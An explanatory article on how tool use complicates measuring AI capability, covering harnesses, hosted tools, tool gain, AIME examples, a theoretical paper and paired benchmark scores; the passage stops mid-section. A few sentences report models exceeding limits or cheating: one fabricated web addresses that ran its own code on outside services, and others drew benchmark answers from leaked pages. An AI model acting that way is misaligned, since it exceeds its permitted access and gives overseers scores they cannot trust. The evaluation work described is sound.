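# Measuring AI capability when models make chained calls to external tools

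## What happens when a model chains tool calls within one response?

A large language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot look anything up, run a program or enlarge part of an image by itself, so developers connect it to tools. A tool is software outside the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) that the model can call, such as web search, a Python interpreter or an image cropper. Current models often use several tools before answering a single question. For example, a model may search the web, read a page, search again with better terms and then run a calculation on what it found.

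This makes AI capability harder to measure. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and treat the scores as evidence of what a model can do. If the model had tools during the test, its score also depends on the search engine, the software connecting the model to its tools, the time allowed and what was on the web that day.

### The tool loop

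A model never runs a tool itself. It writes a request, and other software carries the request out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's question and a list of tools. Each entry describes what the tool does and what inputs it accepts. The model receives this description but never the tool's code.
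2. The model reasons about the question. It then either answers or writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs.
3. If the model has written a request, the program runs the operation.
4. The program sends back the whole conversation so far, with the result added at the end. The result is now in the model's context, meaning the text and images it can draw on as it writes.
5. The model reasons again, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer, refuses or reaches a length limit.

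A tool call is one structured request together with the result returned to the model. Chained tool use means several tool calls within one response, where later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Three unrelated searches sent together do not form a chain. According to Microsoft's documentation for its search service, the model in the simplest mode forwards the user's query straight to the search tool with no multi-step planning, whereas a reasoning model manages the search process itself.

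Inspect, a framework for running AI evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the work the same way. UK AISI's *Tool Basics* gives the model the question "What is 1 + 1?" and a tool that adds two numbers. The model writes a request containing the two numbers, and Inspect runs the function and returns the sum to the model. According to OpenAI's *Using tools*, the model decides whether to call a tool unless the developer forces the choice, so a test "with tools" can include questions on which the model called none.

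To call a tool, a model must follow a calling protocol, which sets the format and turn-taking for tool calls. Familiarity with the format can affect how reliably a model calls tools. Anthropic publishes fixed formats for a few common tools, including a text editor and a command line, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

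### A worked example

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a cliff railway and asks how steep the track is, in degrees. A sign beside the lower station is too small to read in the full picture. The railway and all the figures here are invented.

| Step | What the model does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasons that the sign may name the railway, and requests an enlarged crop of that corner | An image in which the sign reads "Pellow Head Cliff Railway" |
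| 2 | Searches for "Pellow Head" | Results about a hotel |
| 3 | Reasons that these are no use, and searches for the railway's full name with "length" and "height" | A local history page: the track is 212 metres long and rises 64 metres |
| 4 | Reasons that 212 metres is the sloping side of the triangle, and asks Python for the angle whose sine is 64/212 | 17.57 |
| 5 | Writes the answer | |

The user sees something like "The Pellow Head Cliff Railway climbs at about 17.6 degrees," with a link to the history page and perhaps a note that the model searched the web. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the tool calls, their results, the final answer and any visible reasoning. Here it would show the wasted search and the choice of the sine. If the model had mistaken 212 metres for the horizontal distance, Python would still have run without error, but it would have returned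 16.8 degrees.

Someone who has only the final answer cannot tell whether the model read the sign, recognised the railway from its training data, or found a page that already gave the gradient.

### The model, the harness and the system

The model, the tools and the harness together produced that answer. The model chose where to crop, how to reword the search and which formula to use. The tools enlarged the image, found the page and did the arithmetic. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software around the model that offers tools, runs calls, manages context and decides when to stop. A harness can be very simple. One that UK AISI supplies with Inspect repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the model submits an answer.

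A test with tools scores the model, tools and harness together as one system. Developers often change more than one of these parts at once. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new combination finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol setup on Mind2Web, a website-task benchmark. Readers cannot tell from that figure how much faster the new model would have been in the old harness.

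A natural first step in separating the parts is the no-tool condition, a run of the same model on the same items with every tool removed. The difference between the two scores is the tool gain:

tool gain = score with tools − score in the no-tool condition

Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. According to hugobowne in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, so its tool gain was 7.9 percentage points. A tool gain can also be negative, for instance if a search leads the model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right.

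### Hosted tools and what they hide

In the loop described above, the evaluator's own program runs every call and can log every result. A hosted tool runs on the model provider's servers instead, so an outside evaluator controls and sees less of it. The evaluator switches the tool on and sends the question, and that single request may trigger several searches or code executions before anything comes back. If the provider's Python environment can also crop images, the entire railway example could take place inside one request.

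UK AISI's *Standard Tools* explains that the Inspect framework's web search tool can use either a search service built into the model's own platform or an external one, such as Tavily, that works with any model. If the evaluator names no external service, Inspect uses the built-in ones. The same code then gives an OpenAI model OpenAI's search and a Claude model Anthropic's search, so comparing the two models partly compares two search products. Naming a single external service for every model removes that difference, but it may also mean testing each model with a search tool that its users never encounter.

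Where code runs can also affect whether a chain of calls succeeds. Inspect's python() tool runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the evaluator sets up. Its code_execution() tool runs on the provider's servers if the provider supports this, and otherwise falls back to python(). UK AISI describes the hosted version as stateless, so files from one call are gone by the next. A model that saves a table in its first call and tries to reopen it in its third could therefore succeed in the sandbox but fail on the provider's servers. Hosted tools can also make some chains impossible. For example, Google's Gemini 2.x models cannot combine the company's built-in search with other function tools, although Gemini 3 and later models can.

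Evaluators have some control over hosted tools. They can cap the number of searches and exclude particular websites, and OpenAI lets them restrict search to cached or indexed pages. But these settings do not freeze the search index or how the engine ranks results. Providers also set their own limits. Anthropic's servers pause a chain that runs for too many rounds, and the evaluator's program has to send the conversation back for the model to continue. A harness that treated the pause as a final answer would record a failure. Anthropic's *Server tools* says the limit is higher for requests submitted in batches, so the submission method can affect how far a chain gets before it pauses.

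The record the evaluator gets back is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Web search tool* shows that the evaluator receives the address and title of each search result, but the page content is encrypted. Citations quote at most 150 characters. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can also write code that filters the results before they enter its context. An evaluator who wants to check whether a page gave away the answer may have to visit the page later, and it may have changed by then.

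OpenAI's search tool usually, but not always, reports the queries the model used. OpenAI returns the full list of pages consulted and the output of hosted Python code only on request. It does not return the model's raw reasoning between calls, even though this takes up space in the context and the customer pays for it. Running every tool locally would not give the evaluator access to that reasoning, because OpenAI still hosts the model.

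Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem but require more work from whoever builds the harness. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning in context while the model is still making tool calls, and to drop that reasoning when a new turn begins after a final answer.

### How tool use moved inside reasoning

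Early work relied heavily on prompting. ReAct, a method that researchers at Princeton and Google introduced in 2022, used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples for the model to follow. Each example alternated between written thoughts, actions such as Wikipedia lookups, and the results. Other researchers trained models to use tools. Meta's Toolformer (2023) learned to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text, but it could not use one tool's output as another's input.

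In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's system card for the pair describes them cropping images, searching the web and running Python during that chain of thought. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) also reported a change in training: the company used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good outcomes, to teach the models when to use tools as well as how. A model asked how California's summer energy use would compare with the previous year's could search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave o4-mini's score on a mathematics competition with Python available and warned against comparing it with the scores of models that had no tools.

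Those responses typically took less than a minute. Chains have since grown longer. On November 17, Willison (2026) noted the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. The model can search, open a page, look for text within it and refine its next search based on what it has read. One of OpenAI's sample programs has the model research the economic impact of the drug semaglutide on health systems around the world. The program removes the usual cap on how much search text the tool may return and allows 15 minutes for the request.

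### What can change a score while the model stays the same

The first is the set of tools. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* described a test of the code-based filtering mentioned above. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without the filter on two benchmarks of difficult web research, keeping each model's weights the same. Anthropic found that the filter improved performance by an average of 11% while the models took in 24% fewer input tokens (the small units of text that models process).

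The harness also affects results because it supplies the instructions and determines what stays in context. After launching o3, OpenAI revised the model's results on two visual benchmarks to reflect a changed system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. Adjusting the system prompt is part of elicitation, the work on prompts, tools and harness to bring out a model's best performance. A capable model can score low if elicitation is weak.

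A budget also limits the tokens, tool calls, time or money a model can use on an item. In one of UK AISI's examples, a cybersecurity exercise, the model gets 30 messages in total and three minutes for each command. Some budgets are easy to overlook because they are defaults. OpenAI suggests lifting its default cap on returned search text for some evaluation runs, which might otherwise stop before the model has looked at enough pages. Failed searches count against the limit in Anthropic's search tool, so an unreliable connection can use up a model's allowance.

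Finally, the web changes as pages appear and disappear and search companies adjust their engines. OpenAI warned in 2025 that others might not be able to reproduce its browsing results exactly, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service used different search backends. It later changed SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, so that it no longer needed an internet connection, which eliminated what OpenAI called "a primary source of variability in model performance."

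A model that searches the web during a test may also find material derived from the test that gives clues to the answers. This is called search-time contamination. OpenAI saw it when models found blog posts that reproduced sample problems from a benchmark. One defence is a blocklist of sites or pages that the search tool may not return during an evaluation.

The Claude Mythos Preview test on Humanity's Last Exam included all four. "With tools" meant web search, page fetching and code execution. The harness compacted the context every 50,000 tokens, the total budget was 3 million tokens, and a blocklist covered sites known to discuss the exam. Anthropic then used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and regraded the confirmed cases as incorrect.

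## Should a score earned with tools count as the model's own?

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems* reproduces the rules, which forbid calculators and computers. AI developers also use the contest as a benchmark. The version in UK AISI's *AIME 2025* has 30 problems and counts a response as right only if its final number matches the official answer.

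OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists o4-mini's score on AIME 2025 as 92.7% without tools. With a Python interpreter, the model scored 99.5%, while o3's score rose from 88.9% to 98.4%. The test has 30 problems, so o4-mini went from missing about two per run to missing one in roughly every seven runs. OpenAI warned against comparing the higher figures with no-tool scores and acknowledged that a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty of the AIME exam".

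The scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 100% on the same benchmark without tools by December 2025. But the o4-mini case is still a good place to start, because the contest problems show exactly what an interpreter changes.

### One problem, two ways to solve it

The last problem on the first 2025 paper concerns ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), each no larger than 3⁶ (729). Contestants must count the triples for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ (2,187) and give the last three digits of the count.

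LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME I Problem 15*, a worked solution from a maths-teaching company, relies on insight:

1. The cube of a number that is not a multiple of 3 is always one more or one less than a multiple of 9. The three cubes can therefore add up to a multiple of 9 only if exactly one of the numbers is a multiple of 3, or all three are.
2. Suppose exactly one is. There are 3 choices for its position, 243 for its value and 486 for one of the other two numbers. Exactly one value then works for the last number, which gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
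3. Suppose all three are. Dividing each number by 3 leaves a smaller version of the same problem, and similar reasoning gives 531,441 triples.
4. The total is 885,735, so the answer is 735.

The hard part is seeing why exactly one value works in step 2, which takes some knowledge of how cubes behave in modular arithmetic.

A model with Python can skip all of this. Three nested loops can check all of the roughly 387 million triples. A slightly better program lists the remainders of all 729 cubes, goes through every pair (a, b), and looks up how many values of c complete the sum. It checks about half a million pairs and needs no theory of cubes.

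The item therefore tests different things in the two conditions. Without tools, the model has to find the structure of the problem and do the arithmetic correctly. With Python, it only has to turn the question into a correct program that runs fast enough. Two other problems on the paper can each be solved by checking about 40,000 cases, but some of the geometry problems give a program much less to enumerate. The interpreter helps far more on some items than on others, and the overall score combines them.

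Marking only the final answer hides the difference between solving a problem by reasoning and getting the answer with a tool. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 15* includes a reader's solution that used a faulty argument to reach a count of 177,147. Another reader ran "a simple program" and found that this was too small by a factor of five, so the first reader multiplied by five. The final answer is correct, and the AIME would have given it full marks. Even a correct search can find the answers without proving that there are no others. The first problem on the exam asks for all number bases above 9 with a certain property. A loop quickly finds bases 21 and 49, but only the algebra in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* shows that no larger base works.

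### Three quantities a score may estimate

A system's score may also be useful evidence about the model inside it, depending on what the reader wants to know. Let S(M, T, H, B) be the average score of model M on a fixed set of items, with tools T, harness H and budget B. Evaluators may want any of three quantities.

**Unaided performance** is S with no tools. It suits scientific comparison, such as testing whether a new training method has made a model better at finding mathematical structure. For that purpose, 92.7% is the more useful figure for o4-mini, because in the run with tools the model could have written a loop instead of finding the structure.

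**Performance in use** is S with the tools, harness and budget of a named product on a given date. It is useful for deciding whether to buy that product. In OpenAI's tests on past ChatGPT queries, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors with search and 88.0% without. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company that blocks web search for its staff.

**The elicited maximum** is the highest S that anyone could realistically reach by changing T, H and B. It suits risk assessment. Before releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI concluded that neither model had reached its "High" risk threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Such a finding concerns what people could get the model to do, and someone planning to misuse a model can add tools that the evaluator left out. Apart from sampling error and leaked answers, one test shows only that the maximum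 is at least as high as the score, so a low score is reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to raise it.

The 99.5% on AIME roughly estimates o4-mini's performance for people who have Python switched on and sets a lower bound on the elicited maximum, but it does not estimate the model's unaided performance. Measuring each of these quantities may also require a different harness, so it helps to choose the quantity before running the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes a similar approach in its 2026 draft guidance on benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guidance as starting with defining the objective, then moving on to running the evaluation and reporting the results.

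### Do tools belong to the capability?

The simplest argument for unaided scores is that they make the cleanest comparison, because neither model can win by having a better search engine. On AIME 2025, unaided scores also separated the models more clearly. o4-mini led o3 by 3.8 percentage points without tools, but by only 1.1 with Python. In OpenAI's results with tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% and the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9%. The difference is about a quarter of one problem, which is almost no evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

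Unaided results are also easier to credit to the model. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who stressed that the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and "no tools or internet". The Decoder argued that this set the model apart from systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combine neural networks with symbolic software.

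The main weakness of this position is that removing tools does not affect every model equally. A model that learned to call tools in training, as o3 and o4-mini did, may have to rely on methods its training neglected, while a model trained only to reason in text loses nothing. Testing without tools could therefore understate the first model's ability but not the second's. Defenders of unaided scores can reply that o4-mini still scored a high 92.7% without tools, so training with them did not leave it helpless. They can also reply that the scores still show what each model can do in text alone. That narrower claim holds, but it means giving up the idea that an unaided score measures a model's general ability.

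Other people argue that if a developer trains and sells a model with tools, a test without them measures a product that few people use. For example, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 86.3% with Python on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether models can reason about high-resolution screenshots of professional software. OpenAI says scores are "much lower" without Python and recommends switching it on for vision tasks like these. A customer who saw only the score without Python would underrate the product.

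However, a product is hard to measure consistently. A mediocre model with an excellent search engine could outscore a better model with a poor one, and the result could change when either company updates its search. Even a developer's own tests may not match what it sells. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.2 benchmarks in a research environment and says ChatGPT's output may differ slightly in some cases. The best reply is that evaluators should name and date the system and test it as customers receive it, since removing the tools would only take the test further from the product. Still, these scores rank products, and buyers should not assume the models inside them rank the same way.

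A different argument is that using tools well is itself an ability of the model. When a model uses Python to list the remainders of 729 cubes, it has to think of that approach, write the program and recognise what the output means. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) treats knowing when and how to use code as something a model must learn, and uses reinforcement learning to teach it. Models also differ in how they handle the same kind of task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of the models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, consistently alternated between different sets of tools within one line of reasoning, which the paper considered wasteful because it made the runs much more expensive. Another model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, repeatedly got the format of its calls wrong, which made it less accurate and less efficient.

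OpenAI's results from August 2025 suggest that the ability to use tools is partly separate from unaided reasoning. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, a model uses tools to solve a customer's problem while the customer may also take actions.

| Model | AIME 2025, no tools (%) | τ²-bench telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| o4-mini | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| o3 | 88.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.2 | 35.5 |
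| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.2 | 44.0 |

GPT-5 nano scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.1 mini on AIME but did worse on the customer-service tasks. The order of o3 and o4-mini also reversed. Tool use alone does not explain these reversals, because the customer-service tasks also require conversation and following instructions. Still, a buyer who chose between these models by their unaided mathematics scores could easily pick the wrong one for customer service.

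Sceptics can object that some of this apparent skill is just familiarity with a calling protocol. A model that makes a formatting mistake may still have had a good plan. Evaluators can address this by trying more than one format. When OpenAI had GPT-5 write its tool inputs as plain text instead of JSON, a stricter data format, the model scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs. Evaluators also risk crediting the model with work that the tool did, as when the model runs a loop instead of making an argument about cubes.

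Separating the model's work from the tool's is hard, but if every model has the same tools, harness and budget, differences between their scores mostly reflect how well each model works with that setup. The scores are then reasonable evidence about the models. They do not show that any of the models would have solved the same problems without the tools.

### Lin and Xu's argument that code extends a model's reach

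So far, the interpreter may only save the model time and prevent arithmetic mistakes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) argues, and sets out to prove, that running code also lets a model reach solutions it could not reach in text alone within a practical length.

Lin and Xu's proof compares a text-only model with the same model plus a deterministic tool, which always returns the same output for the same input. They count a solution as within practical reach if the model would write it with at least some small probability, ε. They argue that, for some problems and some value of ε, the model with the tool can reach everything the text-only model can, and more.

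The argument for the "everything" part is that the system with the tool can write anything the text-only model can, by never calling the tool. This shows only that the probability is above zero, but the theorem requires it to be at least ε. A model that calls the tool most of the time might write a particular text solution less often than before, so the argument works best if having the tool does not change how the model behaves when it makes no call.

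For the "and more" part, Lin and Xu imagine a tool that assigns a random string of m bits to each input. A problem requires the string for one particular input. The system with the tool can look it up, but the text-only model has to guess, with a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of being right. If p is the probability that the system with the tool writes the full solution and q is the probability that the text-only model does, then:

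q = p × 2⁻ᵐ

With m = 20 and p = 0.5, q is less than one in two million. For any non-negligible p, q falls below ε if the string is long enough.

Python mostly runs algorithms that a model could in principle work through in writing. Lin and Xu's second theorem deals with this case, which is more realistic than guessing random strings, by counting tokens. Their token budget covers the prompt, the model's writing and everything sent to and from the tool. They treat all solutions that use the same core algorithm as one strategy, which is feasible if the model has any chance of writing at least one version that fits the budget.

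The proof compares how the lengths of a program and of prose reasoning grow with the size of the problem. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, about the same as one that checks a thousand. Checking the numbers one at a time in prose takes more tokens for every extra number. For any token budget, a large enough problem will therefore exceed the budget in prose but still fit as a program. In the AIME problem above, even one token per triple would come to about 387 million tokens, while Lin and Xu's experiments allowed 16,384 per response.

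This theorem has limits that matter for reading benchmark scores. It counts tokens but not running time, so a program that would take centuries to finish still counts as feasible. It also requires only a non-zero chance that the model writes the program, and that chance may be far too small to help in practice. Finally, the theorem shows that an interpreter gives a model more strategies for solving a problem, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem without one. For example, checking every triple in prose is infeasible, but the argument about cubes fits on a page.

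### What happened in the experiment

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with access to Python, and compared it with a text-only Qwen3-8B. Their benchmarks included AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems.

The study measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If Python only made the model more reliable, the text-only model should catch up when it gets many attempts.

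| Attempts (k) | AIME 2025, Python (%) | AIME 2025, text only (%) | Omni-MATH-512, Python (%) | Omni-MATH-512, text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| 16 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 55.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The text-only model did not catch up, even with 256 attempts. The final gap on AIME 2025 is only three problems, but the result on Omni-MATH-512 is more convincing because the set is larger. There, the model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved. The reverse was true of about 9 problems (1.8%).

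Python also helped on problems that did not look suited to computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate to what extent a standard algorithm could solve each problem. Even on the lowest-rated problems, the model with Python was ahead by about 9% at 256 attempts. Transcripts suggest why. On one geometry problem, the model derived an equation, then wrote a loop to test all 10,000 pairs of numbers that might satisfy it. On another, it used code to test a guess before looking for a proof.

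An important flaw in the comparison is that the model with Python had gone through extra reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in the table was the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The gap therefore combines the effects of the tool and the training. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on text alone did not help at high values of k, which makes training a less likely explanation. But a text-only model with the same training would have been a better comparison.

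A further experiment by Lin and Xu bears on whether tool use is a trait of the model. They changed the training to reward correct answers that called Python earlier. On AIME 2025, the first call then came an average of about 1,000 tokens into the response, down from about 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed about the same. Training can therefore change a model's habits with tools, but a benchmark score may not reflect the change.

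All of these experiments used Python on mathematics problems. Lin and Xu extend their argument to search only informally. A text-only model is very unlikely to guess the exact contents of a page it has never seen, so retrieving the page makes new responses possible. Those responses may not be correct, since the page may be wrong or irrelevant, and the model may already know the answer without it. A correct response also shows little if it came from search-time contamination. Lin and Xu make a similar informal argument about chains of different tools, but they claim only that there are some tasks on which a chain helps. They do not discuss cropping or enlarging images. A crop might make small print legible, but their theorems and experiments do not show how often a model would choose the right area or read it correctly.

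## How much do tools change scores, and when do they lower them?

The Qwen3-8B experiments used one small model and one tool. Developers and academics have also tested much stronger models on the same items with and without tools. In some of these tests, tools raised the score by more than 40 percentage points, and in others they lowered it.

### Paired scores for leading models

Several recent pairs come from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report Anthropic published with the models. The two models share weights, but Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic has since upgraded both (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 9, 2026). The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

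| Model | Benchmark | Tools allowed | No tools | With tools | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | Web search, page fetching, code | 60.9 | 65.0 | +4.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | Not named | 91.3 | 93.9 | +2.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | Chartography | Code, image cropper | 42.6 | 86.2 | +43.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | BenchCAD | Code, image cropper | 43.7 | 84.3 | +40.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Humanity's Last Exam | Not named | Not given | 57.2 | Unknown |

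ArXivMath consists of research-level problems from recent mathematics papers. Chartography tests how well a model reads specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of an industrial part and writes code that builds it in three dimensions. The BenchCAD score measures how much the resulting shape overlaps the real one, with 100 as a perfect match. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

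Tools therefore raise the same model's score by about 3 points on one test and by over 40 on another. The small gain on ArXivMath is also uncertain. Mythos 5.1 tried each of the 49 problems four times, so tools raised the number of correct attempts from 179 to 184 out of 196. Anthropic says the model's training data may include some of the papers behind the problems. If so, the no-tool score may be too high and the tool gain too small.

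On Humanity's Last Exam, the Claude models that did better without tools gained less from them. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, a gain of 8.1 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"*. Opus 5 gained 7.0 points from 56.6%, and Fable 5 gained 6.0 from 57.8%. A model with a higher score without tools has fewer wrong answers to correct, but that explains only part of the decline in gains. Opus 4.8's gain equals about 16% of the questions it missed without tools, while Fable 5.1's equals about 10%.

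One possible reason is that search helps little with the questions that remain. The exam's questions are designed so that a quick internet search should not answer them, and the strongest models may already know most of what a longer search would find. But the test conditions also changed. Claude Mythos Preview had a budget of 3 million tokens when it gained 7.9 points, while Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at 1 million. Anthropic also restricted Fable 5.1's page-fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In internal tests, a model with a less restricted tool could make up web addresses that ran its own code on outside services. The restriction prevents this, but it may also stop the model from going straight to a useful page.

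Leaked answers could instead inflate the gain from tools, although Anthropic took the same kinds of precaution as with Mythos Preview. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) corrected the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check flagged three more cases of cheating. This 0.1-point correction is tiny compared with a gain of several points, but it covers only the extra cases that the new check caught.

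Scores with and without tools are harder to pair for other companies' models. OpenAI's announcement has no result for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) reports 41.4% without tools for the older GPT-5.5, but subtracting that from Astra's 57.2% with tools would count the improvement between the two models as an effect of the tools. On ArXivMath, Anthropic compares its models with GPT-5.6 Sol (86.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (66.0%), but both scores are without tools.

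Leaderboards can make the problem worse by ranking scores from different setups together. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first, with 70.0%, but the entry doesn't list a harness or an evaluator. So Kimi's five-point lead over Fable 5.1 could come from a better model, better search or a larger budget.

Tools can also change the gap between models, or which one scores higher. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13.0 points without tools (42.6% against 29.6%) but by only 3.2 points with them (86.2% against 83.0%). On BenchCAD, Fable 5 was slightly ahead of Opus 5 without tools (37.6 against 36.6), but Opus 5 was far ahead with them (82.1 against 67.5). Someone using these BenchCAD scores to choose a model for engineering design would pick differently depending on whether the test allowed tools.

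OpenAI's announcement also includes BenchCAD scores, and its Claude figures match the ones Anthropic obtained with tools. OpenAI doesn't label the row as using tools, although it marks another row "no tools". A reader could easily take Fable 5.1's score of 84.3 as a measure of how well it understands pictures of machine parts, but it scored 43.7 without tools.

A model may not need a tool that its predecessor relied on. GPT-5.2 Thinking used Python to score 86.3% on the screenshot benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro, while GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools.

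### Eight systems on the same six tests

Developers choose which pairs of scores to publish, and they usually publish them for their own newest models. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *TIDE-Bench*, running eight systems with and without tools on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems, with 500 items in each set.

The systems were three sizes of the open-weight Qwen3 model (4B, 8B and 32B), OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and two models trained specifically to use tools, SearchR1 for search and Tool-Star for combining several tools. On the factual questions, the systems relied almost entirely on search, even when they could also run code. On the mathematics problems, the tool was code. Another language model, Kimi K2, judged whether each answer was correct.

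The table gives tool gains in percentage points.

| Test | What it requires | Average gain | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recalling or finding one fact | +25.9 | SearchR1, +62.8 | GPT-5.4, −5.8 |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | +4.1 | SearchR1, +23.2 | GPT-5.4, −9.2 |
| SQuAD v2 | Answering, or recognising that no answer is available | −7.4 | GPT-5, +2.4 | SearchR1, −32.6 |
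| GSM8K | School word problems | −3.3 | GPT-5.4, +0.6 | SearchR1, −14.2 |
| MATH | Competition problems | −2.4 | GPT-5, +0.4 | Qwen3-32B, −8.8 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level problems | −0.6 | Qwen3-4B, +5.0 | GPT-5.4, −8.4 |

Search helped most when a question needed a single fact. It helped much less when the model had to combine several facts, and it lowered scores on SQuAD v2 on average. Code tools helped little with mathematics. On every test, tools raised the score of at least one of the eight systems and lowered the score of at least one other, so none of the averages describes all eight.

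SearchR1 has a large effect on the averages. On SQuAD v2, its score fell from 54.6% to 22.0% with tools. Without SearchR1, the average loss would be 3.8 points, about half the published figure, though five of the other seven systems also did worse. On HotpotQA, excluding SearchR1 would cut the average gain from 4.1 points to 1.4.

Without tools, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 had similar scores on SimpleQA, at 42.4% and 46.2%. With search tools, GPT-4o's score rose to 73.2%, while GPT-5.4's fell to 40.4%.

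GPT-5.4's 5.8-point fall on SimpleQA is a difference of 29 questions out of 500. At that sample size, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so this fall alone would be weak evidence. But GPT-5.4 also answered 46 fewer questions correctly on HotpotQA and 42 fewer on Omni-MATH, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The smaller changes in the table, such as GPT-5's 0.4-point gain on MATH, could easily be noise.

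For four of the six tests (all but SimpleQA and MATH), Li and colleagues kept the questions that Qwen3-4B did worst on without tools. This selection can inflate that model's tool gain.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even GPT-5.4 is several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The results show that a tool can lower a capable model's score, but not how often this happens with the models people use now.

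### When a tool supplies what the model lacks

Li and colleagues conclude that a tool helps when it addresses whatever limits the model's performance. The clearest case is SimpleQA, where Qwen3-32B scored only 5.8% without tools, presumably because it had never learned most of the facts. Search supplied them and raised the score to 45.0%.

A model may also know exactly how to solve a problem but make mistakes over a long series of steps. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested models on puzzles generated afresh for each evaluation, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the 44 tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has:

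moves = 2ⁿ − 1

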